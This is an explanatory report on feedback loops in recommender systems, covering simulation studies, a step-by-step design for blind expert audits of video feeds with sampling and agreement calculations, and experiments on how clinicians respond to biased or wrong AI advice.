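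Some newer recommenders use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three such designs on data about films, books and local businesses. In the first, the language model invents extra interactions for items that nobody has tried. In the second, it writes profiles of users and items for a conventional recommender to learn from. In the third, it chooses the recommendations itself. The simulation ran for five periods with retraining between them, and the simulated users consumed everything the system recommended. Park and colleagues describe this as a stress test rather than a realistic condition.

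The written profiles were often wrong from the start. For the film data, the language model got 93 per cent of users' occupations wrong, 74 per cent of their ages and 25 per cent of their genders. It labelled many people "film critic", which was not an occupation in the data. But these errors hardly grew. The occupation error stayed above 93 per cent, and the share of users the model took to be men went from 85.9 to 86.8 per cent. This looks much more like a fixed bias than a loop. A domain expert could also catch it by reading a few dozen profiles, whereas a conventional recommender describes people with lists of numbers that an editor can't interpret.

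The popularity of the recommended items kept rising across the periods. In the design where the language model chose the items, the distance between two groups of users in the system's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29, although the groups did not differ noticeably in favourite genres or in the popularity of the items they received. Some growth was to be expected, because the researchers defined the groups by their separation in the last period and then traced them backwards. But a conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none under the same procedure, so the way the groups were defined probably does not explain all of the growth.

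Park and colleagues suggest that the system's earlier recommendations influenced its new ones. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the item in their history that the language model gave most weight to was one the system had recommended. When the researchers replaced half of the recommended items with things the users had actually consumed, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 per cent. That is roughly what one would expect if the model mostly gave weight to recent items, whatever their origin. There is a loop in the sense that old recommendations influenced new ones, but this evidence does not show that the model gave items more weight because the system had recommended them.

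The mixture clearly affected performance. On the film data, recall (the share of users' real choices that the recommendations included) fell by up to 6 per cent over the five periods when users consumed only recommendations, but rose by 24 per cent when half of the new data was genuine. So results from the fully closed loop may be a poor guide to services where people also search and choose for themselves.

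In the design where the language model chose the items, it also recommended things that do not exist, at rates from 4 per cent for films to 13 per cent for local businesses. The model was OPT-6.7B, a small open model from 2022. The researchers tried newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, only for generating content such as profiles, where similar errors appeared. A current system may therefore invent items much less often.

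### What simulated users cannot do

The studies make very different assumptions about people:

| Simulation | How users respond | Training | True preferences known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Choose by own preference, favouring items high in the list | Once, or 90 times | Yes |
| Krauth and colleagues | Rate whatever the system recommends | After each step | Yes |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Accept films by position in the list | 20 rounds | No |
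| Barlacchi and colleagues | Follow the recommender at a set rate, otherwise choose from a pool | Monthly for 24 months | No |
| Park and colleagues | Consume all recommendations, or half | Five periods | No |

None of these simulated users gets annoyed by bad recommendations and leaves. Barlacchi and colleagues and Park and colleagues copied the amount each person consumed from real records, so their recommenders could not lead anyone to consume more. Their simulations therefore cannot reproduce the compulsive use that worries clinicians about video feeds. Chaney and colleagues held tastes constant, so their simulation cannot reproduce loops in which recommendations change what a person likes.

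The simulated environments are also simple. Of the five, only Chaney and colleagues describe new items arriving during the run. In a fixed catalogue, early favourites never compete with new items, which may exaggerate how firmly they hold their lead. No simulation includes outside events, such as a January rise in dieting, so trends are far easier to interpret than in a real log.

The number of training rounds is also a poor measure of how long a loop takes to develop. Twenty-four rounds is two years for a system that retrains monthly and less than a month for one that retrains daily, but the daily system collects far less new data between rounds. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* lists retraining frequency as a likely but untested influence. In the later work by Barlacchi and colleagues, concentration rose more and more slowly over the two years. An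 auditor who arrives late might therefore see a stable but very unequal distribution and conclude that no loop was involved.

Of the traces, concentration on popular items carries over best. It appeared with real and invented starting data, and under both conventional and language-model recommenders, although it was weak in the music simulation. Passive users are only one cause of it. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users chose largely by their own preferences, and retraining still amplified the recommenders' effect on how unequally they consumed items. Growing similarity between users depends much more on the method and the catalogue, and the narrowing of one person's choices depends on how the researcher measures it and what the simulated person does without recommendations. For these two traces, an operator would learn more by simulating its own recommender on its own log, with several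 assumptions about users, than by borrowing a figure from a published simulation.

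## How to design an audit by domain experts

Simulations can suggest what a feedback loop would look like on a given service, but somebody still has to judge whether the real recommendations do harm. There is no standard procedure for having domain experts do this. A working paper by WIK, a German research institute, notes that even platform audits in general lack universal, practical guidance. An operator or regulator can still build a sensible procedure from published methods and the usual precautions of blind review. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on feedback loops, so it helps to know the reason for each step.

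Suppose a video service asks a panel of eating-disorder clinicians whether its feed leads vulnerable young people to increasingly extreme dieting videos.

### State the suspected harm

"Is the feed bad for mental health?" is too broad a question to test. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) breaks such concerns down into risk scenarios. Each scenario specifies who is harmed, their characteristics, what the harm is, how the platform contributes and the possible wider effect on society. One example is a person in their early twenties who is in a personal crisis and whose TikTok feed contains an excessive number of videos about self-harm.

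The people at risk may be different from those who receive the recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that suggests children's books to teachers. All the clicks in its log come from teachers, but an audit would also have to consider the children who end up with the books.

If the suspected harm involves a loop, the scenario also needs to specify which user response the model learns from, how its later recommendations should change, and over what period. The clinicians might write: "When users aged 16 to 20 with signs of an eating disorder finish dieting videos, the feed shows them more extreme dieting videos over the next four weeks than it would have otherwise." They should also write down what would count against this, such as similar users ending up with the same feed even though they happened to get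 fewer dieting videos at the start. It is best for the panel to agree on what "extreme" means before anyone opens a trajectory, or it might fit the definition to what it finds.

An audit plan needs a timeline, which is easy to forget. KInIT's *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), a guide to audits with simulated users from a Slovak research institute, lists the timeline as one of six required parts of an audit scenario. It covers when each account starts to show its interests, how long the audit runs, and the number and length of daily sessions. An audit of real users needs similar decisions, because a feedback loop that takes four weeks to develop will not show up in a week of data.

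Auditors will usually have more scenarios than they have time to test. Meßmer and Degeling sort them into high and normal priority by how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and what the platform already does about it. They advise against multiplying a probability by a severity score, since they think nobody can determine either objectively for harms of this kind. In one of their examples, a young adult with mental health problems swallows chemicals that the feed promoted as medicine. Perhaps few people would do this, but the scenario gets high priority because the damage is irreversible.

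### Choose a trajectory or a matched pair

A single recommendation can be reasonable even when a feedback loop produced it, so the clinicians need to review trajectories, either singly or in matched pairs.

Whole trajectories may be too long to read. A user who watches 200 videos a day gets through 5,600 in four weeks. The service could instead show the first 20 videos from each of days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 28. At 30 seconds a video, each trajectory would take a clinician 50 minutes, and 300 trajectories would take 250 hours. Shorter excerpts would take less time to review but would make gradual changes harder to notice. Each entry should include the date, whether the user searched for the video or the feed supplied it, and how long the user watched.

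A trajectory can show that the content became more extreme, but not that the feed caused the change. A matched pair of feeds can provide evidence of the cause if the two were alike until the service introduced a random difference between them. For example, the service could remove most dieting videos for one week from the feeds of a randomly chosen half of similar users, then return to normal. Two weeks later, clinicians would compare pairs of feeds, one from each half, and choose the more harmful one without knowing which was which. Someone guessing would pick the unaltered feed in about 25 of 50 pairs, and would have less than a 2 per cent chance of picking it in 33 or more. If the clinicians picked it that often, the early difference in exposure probably affected the later feeds. Because the randomisation deals with cause and effect, the clinicians only have to judge harm, which they are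 qualified to do.

Auditors working without the operator's help can pair simulated accounts. In one of KInIT's audits of TikTok, accounts posing as minors and as adults had identical interests, so age was the main difference between them. KInIT also recommends using more than one account for each combination of characteristics, because a single account may have an unusual feed by chance. Another of its audits used 68 accounts, mostly in groups of four that shared a topic and an opinion on it.

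There is some evidence that comparisons also suit people without technical training. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to look for harmful stereotypes in an image generator's output. In preliminary sessions, all 11 participants found it helpful to see results side by side. One asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias, and tried the same prompt with the man in the United States and in Africa. The sessions did not involve recommendations or experts, but this participant, much like a clinician with a matched pair, changed one feature to see what else changed.

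### Draw the sample

The main sample should be random, so that it can say something about the whole service. Suppose 1 per cent of trajectories are faulty and a clinician's sensitivity is 60 per cent. Each trajectory she reads then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 of giving her a fault that she recognises. The probability that she flags at least one real fault in 300 trajectories is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^300 ≈ 0.84.

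To raise it to 95 per cent, she would need to read about 498. The number depends heavily on how common the fault is:

| Share of trajectories that are faulty | Sensitivity | Trajectories needed for a 95% chance of flagging a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 332 |
| 1% | 60% | 498 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 4,992 |

Reading the trajectories in the last row would take more than 4,000 hours at 50 minutes each. For faults that rare, a panel needs a way to find suspicious trajectories before it starts reading.

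A purely random sample can also miss faults that affect only a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of users speak a minority language, 10 per cent of their trajectories are faulty, and nobody else's are. A random sample of 300 trajectories has only a 59 per cent chance of producing a correct flag, whereas a sample of 100 from that group has a chance of over 99 per cent. Differences between languages do occur in practice. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine. Meta's systems proactively detected potentially rule-breaking content at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, probably because the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

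An audit that samples a small group more heavily has to correct for this when estimating an overall rate. Suppose the minority group makes up 5 per cent of users, and the panel confirms faults in 6 of 100 trajectories from that group and in none of 200 from everyone else. The fault rate is 2 per cent among the reviewed trajectories, but the estimate for the whole service is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per cent.

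The panel should also sample by time, taking some trajectories from just after each retraining or version change and some from users' first days on the service. Cases from complaints or monitoring alarms are useful too, but they belong in a separate sample because they are not typical.

Finally, the audit should include seeded cases to measure the clinicians' sensitivity. A small number of these gives only a rough estimate. If a clinician flags 12 of 20 seeded cases, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. The seeded faults should be about as subtle as real ones, since obvious faults would overstate the panel's sensitivity.

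### Get the expert's own judgement first

The clinicians should not see the model's score, the version number or why a case is in the sample. A clinician who knows that the model rated a user as low risk, or that the latest version was supposed to fix the problem, may see what she expects. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to worry about this. Someone outside the panel can keep the hidden information and use it afterwards to compare versions.

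When a model recommends a single action, the expert can write down her own choice first. A pharmacist who audits dose suggestions would read the patient's notes up to the moment of the suggestion and write down a dose before seeing the model's. The outcome should stay hidden too. In the earlier example of a model that predicts death, a physician who knows that the patient died may find the pessimistic forecast more convincing than she would have at the time. Judging the forecast blind at least lets her record any doubts before the death seems to confirm it.

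A video feed has no single correct recommendation to compare with. Here the clinician could look at the first week and note what the user seems to want, any signs of illness, and what kind of later content would worry her. After seeing the remaining weeks, she would answer several questions separately:

- Is this content harmful for this person?
- Does it become more harmful over time?
- Could the user's own searches and follows explain the change?

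A clinician should be free to answer "cannot tell" to any question on the audit form. If the form has only one box for "problem", she may tick it because she finds the videos distasteful, and the analyst may then count her tick as evidence of a feedback loop.

Experts may also need a reminder to use what they know. In preliminary sessions run by Deng and colleagues, people often spotted problems when they thought about places they had lived or jobs they knew well, but most did not do this until the researchers told them to.

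The same precaution can apply to software. *XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that checks a brain-age model's behaviour against the scientific literature. If the model associates greater age with a stronger connection between certain brain regions, the system searches for how that connection changes with age and leaves the direction the model found out of the query. This is meant to stop the search from favouring studies that agree with the model.

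### Have two people rate independently

When two clinicians rate the same cases without discussing them, the service can measure reliability. Suppose each flags 10 of 100 trajectories and they have 5 flags in common:

| | Second clinician flags | Second clinician does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician flags | 5 | 5 |
| First clinician does not flag | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 cases, which sounds impressive. But most of that agreement would have happened anyway, since both leave most cases unflagged. If each had flagged 10 per cent at random, both would have flagged a case with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and neither with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would have agreed 82 per cent of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

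κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each clinician had instead flagged 50 cases and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.8. If each had flagged only one case, and a different one, they would have agreed on 98 per cent of cases, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

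Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are, so comparing it across audits with very different mixes of cases is misleading, and adding many seeded faults can change it considerably. It is better to publish the whole table, which in the example shows that the clinicians agreed on only 5 of the 15 cases that at least one of them flagged. Studies of expert review in other fields give some idea of what level of agreement to expect.

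If the aim is just to find an example of a fault, it is more efficient to read more trajectories once than to have two clinicians read each one. Suppose the two clinicians make independent errors and the panel follows up a case if either flags it. Their combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent, so they need only 356 trajectories for a 95 per cent chance of flagging a real fault. But that takes 712 readings, compared with 498 for one clinician working alone. In practice the second reader probably adds even less, because a subtle fault is hard for both to see. A reasonable compromise is to have two people read a random 100 of the trajectories to estimate reliability.

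### Check the flags before believing them

As in the earlier example of an auditor who read 500 trajectories, most flags will be wrong when faults are rare. If the clinician with 60 per cent sensitivity also has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, she would flag an average of about 17 cases in a sample of 300, of which 1.8 would be real faults and 14.9 would be sound. Only about 11 per cent of her flags would be correct. She has an 84 per cent chance of flagging at least one real fault, but she may not know which of her flags are correct.

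The audit therefore needs a second stage. Another clinician and an analyst with access to the exposure logs could examine each of the 17 cases in detail, which would take too long for all 300. They could check what else was available to the user, whether the change followed a retraining, and what happened to similar users whose early recommendations differed by chance. If this stage keeps 90 per cent of the real faults and 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 69 per cent of the remaining flags will be correct.

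The second stage should use different evidence from the first, because another clinician watching the same videos is likely to make some of the same mistakes. Mixing in a few unflagged cases without identifying them helps keep the adjudicators from assuming that something is wrong with every case, and gives them a chance to find faults the first readers missed. The adjudicators should record the final decision next to the original ratings without overwriting them, because a table compiled after discussion would overstate how well the clinicians agreed on their own.

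### Report the results, including zero

Meßmer and Degeling suggest that an audit report describe the platform as it was during the audit, the people involved, the choice of scenarios and measurements, the results and how far they generalise, and the changes the platform should make. The report of an expert audit should also give the size of each sample, the results on seeded cases, the full table of ratings and the flags that nobody could resolve.

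If the panel confirms no faults in 300 random trajectories, it is tempting to report that the feed is safe. Suppose first that the panel never misses a fault. If a share p of trajectories is faulty, a sample of 300 contains none with probability (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the panel can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent are faulty. (A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the sample size.)

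With a sensitivity of 60 per cent, the limit rises to 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7 per cent. On a service with a million trajectories, up to roughly 17,000 could then be faulty. If the sensitivity is 36 per cent, the bottom of the range from the seeded cases, the limit is about 2.8 per cent. Any real faults that the second stage wrongly dismisses raise it further.

The result is even weaker evidence about small groups. If only 15 of the 300 trajectories came from speakers of a minority language, up to 30 per cent of that group's trajectories could be faulty. And if the panel cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, such as a self-fulfilling forecast that looks correct in every chart, its sensitivity for that fault is zero, and finding none gives no information about how common it is.

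Even an audit that confirms no faults should produce some flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the clinician should flag about 15 sound trajectories in 300. If she flags nothing, she may be unusually careful, or she may have stopped paying attention. Her results on the seeded cases should show which.

When the operator says it has fixed a problem, the panel can repeat the audit with the same scenario and a new sample. Meßmer and Degeling warn that a fix may make harm harder to measure without reducing it, for example if a platform bans certain self-harm hashtags and people move to others.

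### What researchers have tested

Three published protocols cover parts of this procedure: risk scenarios, WeAudit, and a three-round scheme from *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *AISPA* designed its scheme for auditing system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a user's first message. None of the tests of these protocols involved experts looking for feedback loops.

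| Protocol | Who makes the judgements | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios (Meßmer and Degeling) | A mixed group that may include users, researchers and platform staff | Advertising and shopping on TikTok in Germany |
| WeAudit (Deng and colleagues) | Ordinary users, whose reports go to AI practitioners | Images from Stable Diffusion, with 45 users over three weeks |
| Three-round scheme (Lin and colleagues) | A language model, then trained annotators, then three experts | System prompts of 88 AI products |

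Hohlfeld, Hess and colleagues (2024), including Meßmer and Degeling, tried the risk-scenario method, first published only as a proposal, on TikTok in *TikTok's Impact on Consumer Rights*. Their scenario was that Germans aged 18 to 25 overspend or face hidden costs after seeing misleading advertisements in their feeds. They combined a representative survey with a partly automated audit of the app. About 39 per cent of the videos in the audit were promotional, and 62 per cent of the TikTok shoppers surveyed reported at least one bad experience. The researchers also compared TikTok with online shopping in general, which made the 62 per cent look much less alarming because problems on TikTok were within the average range. They rated the risk as "normal".

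The trial shows that the method can turn a vague concern into something measurable. Its evidence came from a survey and software, so it does not show how well experts would judge trajectories. The scenario also did not include a feedback loop, so the trial did not test whether watching or buying led to more promotion later.

In the WeAudit trial, users investigated possible harms, discussed one another's findings and wrote structured reports. Deng and colleagues then interviewed 10 practitioners, who found the results insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. This is encouraging for the reporting step, because findings are of little use if engineers cannot act on them. But the trial could not establish what share of the harms the users found, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful images Stable Diffusion can produce.

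Lin and colleagues' scheme is the closest to a full review process. First, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) marks passages that may protect users or work against their interests, and it is told to include doubtful cases. Trained annotators then reject weak proposals and add passages the model missed. Finally, three experts decide on the labels, and a "problematic" label stands only if all three agree. The final dataset had 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 3,249 instructions. Only 74 of the labels were "problematic", but 34 of the 88 products had at least one. The experts set aside another 29 passages as a grey area, including an instruction never to suggest ending the conversation.

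Before the main audit, six annotators labelled the same 20 passages and reached a pairwise agreement of 0.933. If this is raw agreement, it may be weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because about 97 per cent of the final labels were "protective", and annotators who always chose that label would agree without reading the passages. In the main audit, each annotator labelled a separate subset and the three experts decided together in a meeting, so it provides little further evidence about reliability.

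The unanimity rule also has a cost. Lin and colleagues chose it because a false accusation could unjustly damage a product's reputation. Here is how different rules would perform if each expert had a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and their errors were independent:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 60% | 5% |
| At least two of three agree | 65% | 0.7% |
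| All three agree | 22% | 0.01% |

Requiring all the experts to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost four-fifths of the faults. That trade-off may be acceptable for a public ranking of companies, but not for an internal search for feeds that endanger patients, where a majority rule seems better.

A service could adapt the three rounds to trajectories by having a language model screen far more of them than clinicians could read and pass on the suspicious ones. This would help find rare faults, but each round would miss some. If the model passes on 80 per cent of the faulty trajectories, the annotators keep 80 per cent of those and the experts confirm 60 per cent of the ones the annotators keep, the scheme finds 38 per cent of the faults. The annotators would also see the model's output before forming their own opinion, so the review would lose some of the protection of blinding.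 The clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of trajectories the model did not select, without being told which ones they are.

### Keep some audit labels out of training

An operator that has paid clinicians to label thousands of videos will want to train the model on those labels. This may well improve the model, but it also makes the labels part of a feedback loop, like the pharmacist's approvals in the earlier example.

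"Cascade!", by Kennedy and colleagues, argues that recommendation models can fail through a series of small errors that build on one another, and that human oversight may contribute to those errors. People who assess the quality of a recommender's data can introduce errors that push the system towards poorer recommendations, which may look appropriate at first and get worse over time. The paper also cites research on algorithmic decisions in which human overseers intervened correctly only about half the time, mostly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI.

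"Cascade!" is a three-page position paper with no experiment, so it raises a concern without measuring it. Errors in a loop can also shrink, as they did in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues. An expert's error could fade too if the model keeps receiving independent evidence about the videos. It is more likely to persist if the expert's label decides what the model is allowed to show, and if the next audit relies on experts with the same blind spot.

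An invented example shows how this could mislead an operator. In a feed of 1,000 videos, 100 promote eating disorders. The clinicians recognise 40 of them and label the other 60, which use the language of recovery, as safe. They therefore report a fault rate of 4 per cent. The operator trains the model on these labels, and it stops recommending the 40 recognised videos but treats the recovery style as a safe choice for vulnerable users. Before long, 120 in every 1,000 videos are harmful, all in that style, but the same clinicians review the new feed and report a fault rate of zero.

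Part of the remedy is to keep some labels out of training. Before labelling begins, the operator randomly divides the cases into a set for improving the model and a set for testing it. All the videos and trajectories of one user, and all near-copies of one video, should go into the same set. Otherwise the model could do well on the test by recognising cases it has already seen. Engineers should not repeatedly use the test set to choose between versions, since they would gradually select a model that suits those cases. Burke and colleagues note that an auditor may want to measure a system's effects on different groups without feeding all the measurements back into the algorithm.

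Keeping the training and test sets separate shows whether the model generalises from the clinicians' labels, but it cannot correct the labels. If the same panel labels both sets, it will label the harmful recovery videos safe in both, and the model will pass the test. At least some of the test labels should come from people with different knowledge, such as clinicians from another service or former patients. The operator also needs new trajectories for each audit, because the old ones show what the previous model recommended and how people responded to it.

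## Experiments on whether people notice faulty recommendations and feedback

The calculations for an audit assumed that a clinician would recognise 60 per cent of the harmful trajectories she read. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure for feedback loops, but researchers have studied two abilities that an auditor would need: noticing that a model's advice is wrong, especially when it is wrong in the same way each time, and understanding a system whose past output affects what happens next.

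### A model with a consistent bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model with a built-in fault would mislead clinicians. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

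About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining each prediction by marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of very old patients, so clinicians could in principle have used them to recognize the bias.

Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The models changed this as follows:

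| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be slightly harmful or could reverse more than half of the loss. Other evidence also suggests that heatmaps add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

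In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the biased model did much more harm than the ordinary one did good. If a model without heatmaps behaved like the biased one in a share s of cases and like the ordinary one in the rest, it would do more harm than good when 11.3s > 2.9(1 − s), that is, when s is above about 20 per cent.

The researchers measured diagnoses but did not measure whether anyone noticed the bias. A clinician might have found a prediction odd and still moved her estimate towards it. She also saw only three biased predictions, which gave her little chance of spotting a pattern. An auditor with 100 predictions could sort them by age and see that nearly everyone over 80 had the same prediction.

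### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Radiologists in Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) saw more cases. All 27 of them rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly, using the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

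| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps do not measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost compared with working alone, because correct suggestions presumably helped them on the other mammograms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of deployed systems and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but not of how often it does so in clinics.

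People may respond to human advice in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. So hiding the model's score from an audit panel would not protect a junior clinician who already knew the senior clinician's opinion.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because the study had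 so few readers and Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even in their most experienced group.

A system's omissions can also mislead people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 10 mammogram readers, who read cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They also fixated on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time. But when the tool marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of such cases, up from 21 per cent without the tool.

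The researchers chose a small set of cases with many AI errors, so the percentages are unlikely to match ordinary screening. The asymmetry still matters for audits, because clinicians may be reasonably good at dismissing false alarms from monitoring software and yet look less carefully at the trajectories it did not flag. A feedback loop that hides suitable content from a user may not trigger an alarm.

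### Overseers who knew about the bias

Warning people about a fault does not guarantee that they will correct for it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

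The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a return on borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay generously. A "generic" version, which strongly favoured men, included gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" version excluded them.

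Each professional then chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models. The interface showed how each characteristic had affected the model's grade. The researchers also told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, since the professionals could override its advice in favour of the applicants they preferred.

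The participants already knew about the possible bias, so this was not a failure to notice it. They also had a reason to follow the generic model, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring model was 91 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the fair one.

The research Kennedy and colleagues cite on how often overseers intervene correctly is a later report from the same project. Its explanation, that overseers put their organisation's goals first, is based on interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, who also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. An audit that defines harm in advance supplies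 some of that guidance, but an auditor employed by the operator may still hesitate to report a profitable fault.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

A high acceptance rate may mean that people are deferring to a bad model or making sensible use of a good one. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to tell which. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images alone, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's answers visible. The AI disagreed with the clinician's original diagnosis in 499 of the 1,300 readings. The clinicians accepted its answer in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

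It might seem that the clinicians accepted too much and were bad at knowing when to object. But the AI alone was right on 95 of the 100 images, so across all 13 clinicians it gave a wrong answer in 65 readings. The accepted cases include 16 of these, and the 33 correct rejections must be another 33. That leaves at most 16 more among the 71 rejections after which the clinician was also wrong. The possible totals are therefore:

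| Clinician's response to the disagreement | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 379 | 16 |
| Rejected | 55 to 71 | 33 to 49 |

The clinicians rejected 67 to 75 per cent of the AI's wrong answers in these disagreements, but only 13 to 16 per cent of its right ones. If they had rejected 104 answers at random, they would have caught about 10 to 14 wrong ones. They clearly had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Most of their rejections were still mistaken because wrong answers were rare. For the same reason, most flags in an audit can be false alarms even when the auditor is fairly good.

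They would have done better still if they had accepted the model's diagnosis every time. They would then have been right in 434 to 450 of the disagreements, instead of 412. An acceptance rate of 79 per cent was therefore too low for this model and these images, though it would be worryingly high for a model that was wrong in half of its disagreements with clinicians.

Results varied with experience, which the averages don't show. After rejecting the AI's answer, otology professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30, but junior residents in only 8 of 48. An operator that counted every rejection as a possible model fault would receive many poor reports from its least experienced reviewers.

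These figures warrant caution. The clinicians had made their original diagnoses three months earlier, so one who appeared to accept the AI's answer may simply have changed her mind. In 33 readings, clinicians switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had given the right one. The researchers also excluded images of completely normal ears and images on which the two specialists who set the correct answers disagreed, so both the AI and the clinicians might do worse in ordinary practice.

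When clinicians accept a model's answers, they can also feed a loop, as in the earlier example of the pharmacist's approvals. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the biases that arise when clinicians work with AI. If a hospital retrained the ear model on final diagnoses, the 16 wrong answers that clinicians accepted would enter the training data as correct and appear to be independently confirmed. The acceptance rate could then rise without any improvement in the diagnoses.

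### Misreading feedback and accumulation

Experiments on the other ability, understanding feedback itself, began long before modern recommendation models. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used a game about the supply of beer in which players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each ordering from the next. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. Customer demand rises once, early in the game, and then stays constant.

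A sensible player would raise her orders to the new level, add a little to rebuild her stock and then wait. But players who ran short tended to keep ordering more, without fully allowing for the beer already on its way. When it all arrived, they had far too much and cut their orders sharply. Stocks and orders swung widely, and costs were far higher than they would have been under a better ordering rule.

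Players often blamed customers for these swings, although demand had changed only once. An auditor could make the same mistake by attributing a rise in dieting videos to growing public interest when the service's earlier recommendations had caused it.

Part of the difficulty remains even without delays or other players. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed people how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Most could say when the most customers entered, but many could not say when the shop was fullest, although this requires no advanced mathematics. The shop keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the number leaving catches up with the number entering. Common mistakes were to choose the time when the most people entered or the time when entries exceeded exits by the most.

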